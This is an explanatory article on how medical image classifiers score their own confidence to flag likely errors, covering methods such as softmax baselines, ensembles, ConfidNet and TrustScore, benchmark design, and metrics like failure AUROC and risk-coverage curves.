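# Benchmarks of confidence-based failure detection in medical image classifiers

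## What failure detection is and how it is tested

A medical image classifier, today usually a deep neural network, assigns an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion to one of a fixed set of classes, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". All classifiers make mistakes, and failure detection is the attempt to find them at the time of use, when nobody yet knows the right answer. The system gives each prediction a numerical confidence score, keeps the predictions with high scores and refers the rest to a clinician. Researchers also call failure detection misclassification detection, and they call the option to withhold a prediction selective prediction, selective classification or the reject option.

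The importance of failure detection depends on how the classifier is used. When the classifier serves as a second reader, a human looks at every image anyway, although Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, point out that wrong predictions can mislead even experts. In automated triage, some images may have no human reader, and a few systems already leave the AI only the cases on which its confidence is high.

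### One X-ray through the system

When a system built to detect pneumonia receives an X-ray, its network computes one raw number per class from the pixels. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, say 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 for no pneumonia. Like an ordinary classifier, the system then predicts the more probable class.

Failure detection adds a confidence score and a threshold. The simplest score is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.93. Many papers call this softmax baseline the maximum softmax probability or maximum softmax response. With a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts the prediction. If the score were 0.62, the prediction would still be pneumonia, but the image would go to a radiologist.

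Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write the rule in general form. For an image *x*, a confidence score *g* and a threshold *τ*, the system returns the classifier's prediction if *g*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and filters the case out otherwise. Any number that tends to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones can serve as *g*. It need not be a probability or come from the classifier's own output, so very different methods can provide it.

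X-rays often show several conditions at once. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for four of them: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The system gives each condition a probability and an uncertainty, which is greatest when the probability is 0.5. One version accepts an image if at least one of the four predictions is certain enough and otherwise refers it, so an accepted X-ray can still have three doubtful findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) treats each pair of X-ray and finding as a separate decision, with up to twelve per image. Failure rates reported in different papers therefore do not always measure the same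 thing.

Developers normally choose the threshold using validation images, which have known answers and are kept apart from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues describe two practical targets: refer a fixed share of cases, such as 20%, or refer enough cases to leave at most 5% errors among the rest. In their own trial on ordinary photographs, a threshold set for a target error rate worked on new images of the same kind but began to fail once they corrupted the images.

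### Right or wrong, accepted or referred

In this literature, a failure is a wrong prediction on one image. Each prediction is right or wrong, and the system either accepts or refers it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented batch of 1,000 X-rays, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong.

| | Accepted | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | 760 (work saved) | 140 (false alarms) |
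| **Wrong prediction** | 40 (silent failures) | 60 (failures caught) |

Coverage is the share of images on which the system keeps its prediction, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The error rate among those 800 is 5%, half the rate without referral. A higher threshold would generally leave fewer silent failures but create more false alarms. A threshold high enough to refer every image would eliminate silent failures but make the classifier useless.

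Silent failures are the dangerous outcome. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines them as cases in which the classifier is wrong and the confidence score fails to flag the error. The terminology can be confusing. Bungert and colleagues call a silent failure a "false negative" because the system did not detect the failure, while Jaeger and colleagues count it as a false positive in their formulas because they use "positive" for a prediction that the system trusts. Neither label refers to whether the patient is ill, so a silent failure can be either a missed pneumonia or a diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it.

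The table also counts a referred image as solved, which may be too generous. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions in an online survey. Among conditions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong, clinicians without any AI left 31% of those that needed treatment untreated. When the system hid its prediction and displayed a message that it deferred to them, they left 42% untreated. The confidence intervals are wide, but the difference was statistically significant. A bad confidence score cannot explain it, because the experimenters used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The clinicians apparently reacted to the message itself. Failure detection benchmarks miss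 this effect because they measure only how well predictions are sorted.

### Where the errors come from

Whether a score has any chance of catching an error depends on what caused it.

Some images are ambiguous because the evidence may be faint or absent. Aperstein and colleagues note that a diagnosis often needs laboratory results or clinical context that no X-ray contains. Errors on such images should be the easiest to catch, since a good classifier would give each image a probability near the middle, but this does not always happen. When Bungert and colleagues mapped a skin-lesion classifier's errors on images from a new hospital, most silent failures lay along the border between benign and malignant, where confidence should have been low.

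Some apparent errors come from wrong labels. A benchmark counts a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the label, and the labels in NIH ChestX-ray14, a widely used American collection of chest X-rays, come from automated reading of radiology reports. Chapagai and colleagues think some of their classifiers' false positives on this collection were probably real findings that the labels had missed. In such cases the classifier is right and may well be confident, but the benchmark counts a silent failure against every confidence score that rates the prediction as reliable.

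Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images the classifier is used on. Bungert and colleagues distinguish corruption (blur, noise, changed brightness), acquisition shift (a new hospital, scanner or protocol) and manifestation shift (a variant of the disease that was absent from training). In one of their examples, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion made the skin look smoother, as it does in benign lesions, and the classifier failed silently. Jaeger and colleagues add images that belong to none of the training classes, so any class the classifier predicts is wrong.

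A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that has learned to recognise the drain can do well on average and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

Those patients form a hidden subgroup, a set of cases that the labels do not mark and on which the classifier does worse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that such groups can arise from rarity, poor labels and subtle visual signs as well as from shortcuts. They re-examined a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up only 38 of the 643, too few to lower the overall figure much. Some groups may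 not correspond to anything a hospital records. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail and found that classifier performance differed more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the gaps.

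### The softmax baseline and two neighbouring problems

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the softmax probability of the predicted class to detect errors, and this method is the standard point of comparison. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the paper's network assigned an average probability of 86% to its wrong predictions and 91% to random noise, so the probability is badly misleading as a literal chance of being right. But right predictions tended to get even higher probabilities. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one had the higher probability 97% of the time on MNIST and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs. Researchers call this percentage the failure AUROC, and guessing would achieve 50%.

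The MNIST result also shows why failure detection differs from calibration. Calibration requires scores to match frequencies, so that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, whereas failure detection depends only on the order of the scores. Failure detection also differs from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for images unlike the training data, because a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a typical one.

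### The four parts of a benchmark

A failure detection benchmark combines a classifier, a set of confidence scores, a set of test images and a metric, and each can bias the result.

The classifier matters because some scores require a change in how it is trained. The altered classifier makes different mistakes, so the score is in effect tested on a different set of failures. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up task of telling apes from bears. Three methods assign identical confidence scores to the same images, yet their failure AUROCs differ. The method with the highest failure AUROC is the one whose training made the classifier less accurate, because the added mistakes were easy to detect. To limit such effects, Bernhardt and colleagues kept the network design and training the same across scores wherever they could. Some earlier comparisons had taken the softmax baseline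 from a network trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units, while the other scores came from networks trained with it.

Comparisons of confidence scores depend on which methods are included and how carefully each is tuned. Jaeger and colleagues count four research communities that all state the goal of catching classifier errors, but each used its own baselines, so closely related methods had never been compared with one another. Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings for one method, which measures distances inside the network, that gave competitive accuracy on two of their six datasets. On breast ultrasound its classifier was right 56% of the time, compared with 74% for the baseline's, so the method's poor result is weak evidence against the idea behind it. Numerical rounding can also weaken the baseline. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit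 arithmetic rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, which erased their order and in one case cut the failure AUROC from about 95% to 86%.

The test images determine which causes of error a benchmark covers. Bernhardt and colleagues focused on in-domain images, those from the same source as the training data, arguing that most images in practice will be of this kind, though one of their datasets, of colon tissue, takes its test images from different clinical centres. Bungert and colleagues regard distribution shift as the main source of failures and built their benchmark around it. The number of test images also matters. The breast ultrasound dataset has 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, so methods are compared on roughly 40 wrong predictions.

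The two groups disagree about which metric to use. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer to measure ranking alone, because a more accurate classifier leaves fewer errors among accepted cases even if its confidence score is no better. Jaeger and colleagues reply that preventing an error is as good as catching it, and that a metric should reward both. The best-scoring method can therefore depend on the metric, even when the predictions are the same.

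These choices affect whether a benchmark can show that any method beats the softmax baseline, and whether any score, including the baseline, catches the confident errors that come from shortcuts and hidden subgroups. Researchers have tried to beat the baseline for a decade, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform. Good average performance doesn't show that a score catches confident errors, because the score could rank most errors correctly and still assign high confidence to predictions for the few dozen patients whom the classifier consistently misclassifies.

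## How the confidence scores are computed

The softmax baseline uses only the probability of the predicted class. Other scores add information such as the probabilities of the remaining classes, the outputs of several networks, examples of past errors, or the distance between the new image and the training images. Some scores measure uncertainty instead of confidence, so researchers reverse their sign before ranking the predictions.

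### Scores from a single output

The network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and softmax converts these logits into probabilities, where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. The softmax baseline uses the probability of the predicted class as the confidence score. It needs no extra computation, because the classifier already calculates this probability, and it works even on a closed product that reveals only its probabilities. It assumes that predictions with higher probabilities are less likely to be wrong, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that softmax produces normalised scores for every input, including images quite unlike the training data. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards a high probability for the right class but does not directly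 force the probabilities to match how often the classifier is right.

Jaeger and colleagues also test the maximum logit, which is the classifier's largest output before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1. The maximum logit also reflects their overall size, which some researchers consider useful for spotting images of unfamiliar classes.

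Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities and measures how widely they spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, the maximum is 1 bit.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score based on the sum of the squared probabilities, *g* = Σ *p*ₖ²:

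DOCTOR = (1 − *g*) / *g*

*g* is the probability that two classes drawn independently at random from the network's predicted probabilities are the same, so 1 − *g* is the probability that they differ. Dividing 1 − *g* by *g* gives the odds that they differ, which rank the images in the same order.

The theory behind DOCTOR starts from an ideal rule that refers an image when its true chance of error, which is unknown, exceeds some level. Granese and colleagues prove that this chance lies between 1 − √*g* and 1 − *g* if the network's probabilities are exactly right, and that the bounds loosen as the probabilities get worse. With exactly right probabilities, however, the chance of error is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, so no other ranking, including DOCTOR's, can improve on the softmax baseline.

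The scores can rank the same images differently. Suppose a three-class skin-lesion classifier gives image A the probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and image B the probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and almost 0. The softmax baseline rates A as safer. DOCTOR gives A 1.27 and B 0.98, and the entropies are 1.37 and 0.99 bits, so both rate B as safer because almost none of its probability falls on the third class. If the probabilities were accurate, the classifier would be wrong on 40% of images like A and 45% of images like B, so the baseline's order would be correct. Entropy and DOCTOR can do better only when the probabilities are inaccurate and their spread over the other classes indicates the inaccuracy.

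Temperature scaling, a remedy for overconfidence that divides all logits by a constant before softmax, can change the ranking when there are more than two classes. In the same example, a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities of A and B from 0.60 and 0.55 to about 0.46 and 0.52, which reverses their order. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, and Bernhardt and colleagues both make the common claim that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, which is always true only for two classes.

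### Two classes and the choice of cut-off

Many medical tasks have only two classes, and here the three scores are usually interchangeable. Call the larger probability *m* and the smaller one 1 − *m*. At a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier predicts the class with probability *m*, so the softmax baseline equals *m*. The sum of squares is

*g* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)² = 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*)

As *m* rises from 0.5 to 1, the product *m*(1 − *m*) falls from 0.25 to 0. DOCTOR therefore falls from 1 to 0, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. Because both scores depend only on *m* and always fall as *m* rises, they rank any set of images the same way the baseline does.

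| Probability of pneumonia | Softmax baseline | Entropy (bits) | DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Published results do not always match this identity. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews that are either positive or negative, Granese and colleagues report a failure AUROC of 84.4% for DOCTOR and 83.7% for the softmax baseline. They also test a variant, (1 − p)/p, where p is the top probability. It must rank images the same way as the baseline for any number of classes, yet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they report 68.5% for the variant and 93.8% for the baseline. Because the rankings are identical in theory, these gaps must come from the computation, perhaps from rounding or from the range of thresholds, so small reported advantages for DOCTOR deserve some suspicion.

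The probability of the predicted class can differ from the maximum probability when the cut-off isn't 0.5. Developers often lower the cut-off because missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm. For pneumonia and for diabetic eye disease, Bernhardt and colleagues chose the cut-off that produced false alarms on 20% of the healthy validation images. Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and an X-ray has a pneumonia probability of 0.35. The classifier predicts pneumonia, so the probability of the predicted class is 0.35, while the maximum probability is 0.65.

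The two versions of the baseline now give different scores. The predicted-class probability gives this X-ray very low confidence, which is reasonable, since about two thirds of such predictions would be wrong if the probabilities were accurate. The maximum, the entropy and DOCTOR do not depend on which class the classifier chose, so they give this X-ray the same score as one with a pneumonia probability of 0.65. They also still give their lowest confidence at a probability of 0.5, although the decision now changes at 0.30. Bernhardt and colleagues left out an entropy-based score on these two tasks because of the changed cut-off.

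If the cut-off for predicting pneumonia is 0.30, every negative prediction has a pneumonia probability below 0.30. Its confidence, measured as the predicted-class probability, is therefore above 0.70. A system that refers only images with a confidence below 0.70 will refer only positive predictions and never catch a missed pneumonia. A hospital that lowers the cut-off to avoid missed disease may need a separate confidence threshold for negative predictions.

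### Scores from several outputs

A single output cannot show how much a prediction depends on chance variation in training. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG and the Laplace approximation therefore combine the probabilities from several plausible versions of the network's weights. Most of these methods have a Bayesian motivation. In Bayesian statistics, a prediction should average over the posterior, which is the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. Computing the posterior exactly is impossible for a large network, so each method uses a different approximation.

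**Monte Carlo dropout** keeps dropout, the random switching-off of units, on when the network is in use, although developers normally turn it off then. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that running the same image through the network several times in this way approximates sampling from the posterior. Bernhardt and colleagues switch off each unit with a probability of 0.1 and make 10 passes, having found no notable benefit from more, while Jaeger and colleagues make 50. The method needs a network with dropout layers but no additional training. All the passes share one set of trained weights, so a mistake the network firmly learned in training may well appear in every pass.

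**A deep ensemble** is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Separate training can lead to quite different solutions, which small variations around one network would not reach. Every member needs a full training run and a full pass, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) consider a serious disadvantage in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. Averaging the members' outputs also changes some of the predictions, so an ensemble makes different errors from any of its members. Bernhardt and colleagues trained five networks and formed five ensembles of three from them. Any two of these ensembles share at least one network, so the variation between them probably understates how much the result would change with entirely new networks.

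**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) creates versions of the model from the values its weights take during training. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to these values, centred on their average, with a simplified description of how they varied together. It then draws several sets of weights from this distribution, 10 in the benchmark by Bernhardt and colleagues, and averages the outputs. SWAG requires a special training schedule and assumes that the movement of the weights during training is a fair guide to which weights are plausible.

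**The Laplace approximation** can be applied to a network that is already trained. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training objective. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide where the change hardly matters. Bernhardt and colleagues apply the approximation only to the last layer, so the rest of the network needs to process each image only once, which limits the computation needed. The method assumes that all plausible weights lie near the trained ones.

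### Average and disagreement

Several outputs contain two kinds of information, an average and a degree of disagreement. Write *p̄* for the average of the probabilities over *T* passes. The entropy of this average splits into two parts:

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*T*) Σ *H*(*p*⁽ᵗ⁾) + *I*

The left side is the total entropy. The sum on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual passes. The remaining term, *I*, is the mutual information, which measures how far the passes differ from their average. It is 0 when all passes give identical probabilities.

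Suppose five passes over one X-ray give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70, while five passes over another all give 0.80.

| Score | Varying passes | Identical passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the predicted class | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DOCTOR, applied to the mean | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.08 | 0 |
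| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.13 | 0 |

Any score that depends only on the mean is the same for both X-rays. The spread and the mutual information rate the first as more doubtful, while expected entropy rates it as safer. For a fixed mean, the total entropy is also fixed, so more disagreement always means lower expected entropy.

Bernhardt and colleagues score ensembles and SWAG by the mean probability of the predicted class, and Monte Carlo dropout by either that mean or the entropy of the mean. None of these scores measures disagreement between the predictions, so none would separate the two X-rays. Any improvement the methods make to the ranking in that benchmark comes from the better probabilities that averaging gives. Jaeger and colleagues score dropout by the mean, the total entropy and the expected entropy, so they do not use disagreement either.

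Researchers often interpret expected entropy as the ambiguity of the image itself and mutual information as gaps in what the network has learned, which more training data could reduce. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, illustrate a dispute over this reading with a coin that may be biased. On one view, a person knows least about the coin when every degree of bias seems equally likely. On another, they know least when they are certain it always lands on the same side but don't know which. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second. Mutual information therefore measures conflict between confident answers more than ignorance in general. Wimmer and colleagues think both kinds of uncertainty are real and link such conflict to shortcuts in the training data.

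### Scorers that learn from right and wrong predictions

A learned scorer uses training labels to estimate when the classifier will fail. The best-known example is ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019. They object that the softmax baseline always takes the largest probability, which is often high even when the prediction is wrong. They would prefer to use the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.93 and the patient has no pneumonia, the true class probability is 0.07.

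With *K* classes, a prediction is always right if the true class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong if it is below 1/*K*. Between these limits, a wrong prediction can have a higher true class probability than a right one. With three classes, for example, a prediction is right if the true class has a probability of 0.45 and the others have 0.40 and 0.15, but wrong if the true class has 0.48 and another class has 0.52. With two classes, both limits are 1/2, so the true class probability separates right from wrong predictions perfectly.

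Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so ConfidNet tries to predict its probability. Developers first train the classifier as usual and freeze it. They then attach a small network of five layers to the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The small network outputs a number *ĉ* between 0 and 1, and training minimises its average squared distance from the true class probability *c*\*:

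Loss = (1/*N*) Σ (*ĉ*ᵢ − *c*\*ᵢ)²

ConfidNet training has an optional further stage, in which developers copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjust the copy for the confidence task, with dropout off and a lower learning rate. The original classifier and its predictions do not change, but each image must then pass through two large networks. Bernhardt and colleagues skipped this stage, which had brought modest gains in the original experiments, so their benchmark tests a slightly weaker ConfidNet.

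Corbière and colleagues illustrate the benefit of ConfidNet with two photographs of house numbers, one of which the classifier gets wrong. Monte Carlo dropout with entropy gives the two almost identical scores, while ConfidNet gives 0.45 to the wrong prediction and 0.89 to the right one. The softmax baseline also separates them, with 0.60 and 0.82, which makes the example less impressive. The paper also points out that entropy cannot distinguish a right prediction with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 from a wrong one with the same numbers reversed, but the softmax baseline has the same limitation.

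ConfidNet's squared error is smallest when its output equals the expected true class probability. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, class *k* is the true class with probability *p*ₖ and then contributes *p*ₖ, so the expected value is Σ *p*ₖ², which is DOCTOR's *g*. On a two-class task with a cut-off of 0.5, a perfectly trained ConfidNet would then rank images exactly as the softmax baseline does. It can improve on that baseline only by learning where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

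DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train the classifier and the scorer together. They compare the procedure to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. A second branch of the network outputs a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure mixes the predicted probabilities *p* with the correct answer *y*, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

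*p*′ = *c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *y*

The loss is the usual cross-entropy on *p*′ plus a penalty, −*λ* log *c*. A low confidence brings in more of the correct answer and reduces the cross-entropy but increases the penalty. For a single training image whose true class has probability *p*, the loss is smallest at

*c* = *λ* / [(1 + *λ*)(1 − *p*)]

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the best confidence is 1 for a true class probability of 0.80, 0.56 for 0.40 and 0.37 for 0.10. The branch therefore learns much the same quantity as ConfidNet on a different scale. Jaeger and colleagues also point out how similar the two methods are.

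During training, the confidence tended to drift towards 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor adjust *λ* continually to keep the penalty near a chosen budget. They also give hints on only half of the images in each batch, because otherwise the network could rely on the hints instead of learning difficult distinctions. Once the system is in use, it receives no hints, and *c* serves as the confidence score. DeVries and Taylor designed this score to detect unfamiliar images, but later work such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also presents it as a score for failure detection.

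*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes its training loss from betting, where a gambler divides a stake among the horses in a race and may keep some of it in reserve. A classifier for *K* classes likewise gets one additional output for the reserve, and all the outputs add up to 1. A large reserve indicates a doubtful prediction. If the true class receives a share *b* of the stake, the reserve is *r* and a winning bet pays *o* times its stake, the gambler ends up with *o* · *b* + *r*. Training maximises the average logarithm of this amount.

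The payoff *o* has to lie between 1 and *K*. If it is lower, the best strategy is never to bet, and if it is higher, the best strategy is always to bet everything. In a two-class task with a payoff of 1.5, a gambler who knows that one class has a 90% chance should keep 30% in reserve. At a 70% chance the reserve should be 90%, and below about 67% the gambler should not bet at all. If the probabilities are accurate, the reserve therefore ranks images in the same order as the softmax baseline, except for ties among the most doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best reserve follows directly from the probabilities, but they argue that the real advantage of their loss is that the network learns different and better internal features. If so, the same network's softmax probability may also improve, and Jaeger and colleagues test both the reserve and the softmax probability.

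### Too few errors to learn from

All three learned scorers need examples of the classifier's errors, and a good classifier makes few. The shortage is worst on the training images, because large networks can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly. DeVries and Taylor found that when the errors ran out, the network began to assign low confidence to images that should have been easy to classify. They created more errors with strong data augmentation, cropping and flipping the images and masking parts of them.

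Images held out of training should show the classifier's errors more realistically, but there are fewer of these images. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data to compare it with the version trained on the classifier's training images. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets, their main measure of how well the score finds errors fell from 57% with the training images to 33% with the held-out ones for a small network. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was about 96% accurate on the training images and 66% on the held-out ones. With 50,000 images in total, that means roughly 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors, and the two versions of ConfidNet performed almost equally well. A larger held-out set would provide more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

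The shortage also explains why ConfidNet predicts the true class probability instead of whether the classifier was right or wrong. A correct prediction with a true class probability of 0.55 was closer to being wrong than one with 0.99, so even correctly classified images provide some information. Corbière and colleagues report in their 2020 paper that training on right-or-wrong labels, or directly on the ranking, gave worse results.

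The shortage of misclassified images to learn from can be much more severe in medical datasets. The breast ultrasound dataset that Bernhardt and colleagues used has only 78 validation images, and the baseline classifier would get about 20 of them wrong. A scorer can hardly learn several causes of failure from so few errors. Granese and colleagues give this scarcity as one reason they designed DOCTOR to need no training of its own.

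### Distances to the training images

Another approach is to compare the new image with the training images. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose TrustScore, a ratio of two distances:

TrustScore = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia for an image that is 3 units from the nearest training image with pneumonia and 6 units from the nearest one without it. The score is 6/3 = 2, which supports the prediction. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.5, and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier would have predicted no pneumonia.

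Distances between raw pixels mean little, so for images researchers usually compare features from inside the network. Bernhardt and colleagues use the features just before the final layer. The full method first removes a chosen share of each class's training images, those with the fewest close neighbours, so that outliers and wrongly labelled images do not distort the distances. On large image collections, Jiang and colleagues skipped this step and compressed the features to 20 numbers to save time.

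TrustScore does not change the classifier, but it must search the features of the labelled training images each time it scores a new image. It also assumes that nearby images in the feature space belong to the same class. This assumption becomes less reliable when the features have many dimensions, because distances then tend to be similar, and Jiang and colleagues found little or no benefit on such data. Under their mathematical guarantee, a low score indicates that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, not that it is wrong. The guarantee does not cover errors that the best possible classifier would also make, which may be common on ambiguous X-rays.

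The Mahalanobis distance, which Jaeger and colleagues include in their comparison, measures how far the new image's features lie from the average of a class, adjusting for how the features normally vary together. Once developers have computed the averages and this variation from the training data, they no longer need the training images.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax output with class centres and computes confidence from the distance between the image's features and those centres. It needs only one forward pass per image, but the network must be trained for DUQ from the start, so a hospital could not add it to an existing classifier. Replacing that classifier might reduce accuracy, as it did on two of the datasets that Bernhardt and colleagues used.

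### What each score requires

A hospital using a closed commercial classifier that shows only its probabilities can choose among the softmax baseline, entropy and DOCTOR, which are equivalent on a two-class task with a cut-off of 0.5. All the other scores require access to the network's internals, a new training run or the training images, which privacy rules may prevent the developer from sharing.

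| Score | Does the classifier need special training? | Passes per image | Are training data needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, entropy, DOCTOR | No | 1 | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No, if it already has dropout | 10 to 50 in the benchmarks | No |
| Deep ensemble | Yes, several separate networks | 1 per network | No |
| SWAG | Yes | About 10 | No |
| Laplace approximation (last layer) | No | 1 | Yes, to fit the distribution |
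| ConfidNet | No | 1 plus a small network, or 2 with an adjusted copy | Yes, to train the scorer |
| DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch | Yes | 1 | No |
| Deep Gamblers | Yes | 1 | No |
| TrustScore | No | 1 plus a neighbour search | Yes, at every use |
| DUQ | Yes | 1 | No |

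## How failure detection is measured

To compare confidence scores, researchers run a classifier on test images with known answers, mark each prediction as right or wrong, and sort the predictions by confidence. Some metrics measure only how well this ranking separates right predictions from wrong ones. Others also improve when the classifier makes fewer errors. Whether an ensemble appears to beat the softmax baseline can depend on the choice of metric.

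### Metrics that judge only the order

Failure AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence. Tied pairs count half:

failure AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (right predictions × wrong predictions)

A classifier with 900 right and 100 wrong predictions has 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. If there are no ties, a failure AUROC of 0.80 means that 72,000 of these pairs are in the correct order, with higher confidence for the right prediction. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Researchers draw this curve by lowering the confidence threshold step by step and plotting the share of right predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

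Failure AUROC covers all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore also report how many errors slip through when the system accepts 80% of the right predictions. They call this the FPR at 80% TPR (false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%), because they count a right prediction as "positive":

TPR = accepted right predictions / all right predictions

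FPR = accepted wrong predictions / all wrong predictions

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and has an FPR of 50% at 80% TPR. The system accepts 720 of the 900 correct predictions and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. It refers the other 230 images to clinicians, including 180 that the classifier got right. The error rate among the 770 accepted predictions is 50/770, or 6.5%, down from 10%, but clinicians review almost a quarter of the images to catch half of the errors. A score that referred 200 images at random would let about 80 errors through and leave the error rate at about 10%.

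If the classifier had made 200 errors instead of 100, then at an FPR of 50% the accepted predictions would include 640 right and 100 wrong ones, an error rate of 13.5%. The number of silent failures would double, but the FPR would not change. Failure AUROC does not depend on the number of errors either.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted predictions changes as the system accepts more of them. Researchers call this error rate the selective risk:

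selective risk = accepted wrong predictions / all accepted predictions

In the example, the curve shows a risk of 6.5% at 77% coverage and 10% at full coverage, where the system refers no cases. With a good confidence score, the risk falls quickly as coverage decreases.

Single points on the curve are easy to interpret. Chapagai and colleagues tested networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, and 56.6% of the findings one network reported were false. Keeping only the half of the findings with scores furthest above the decision threshold reduced this to 42.1%. A radiologist would learn much less from the corresponding failure AUROC, 0.685. Some papers report several points. For example, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, gives the risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

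A benchmark that ranks many methods usually needs a single number, and the most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident of *N* predictions, then

AURC = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ₖ

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N*. Lower values are better. For a classifier with a 10% error rate, a random order gives an AURC of about 0.10 and a perfect order about 0.005. Even a perfect order cannot reach 0, because the system has to accept some errors once coverage exceeds 90%.

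An AURC is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that the same value can be ideal for one classifier and random for another. For example, an AURC of about 0.05 can come from a classifier with a 5% error rate whose confidence scores rank its predictions at random, or from one with a 30% error rate whose scores rank every correct prediction above every wrong one.

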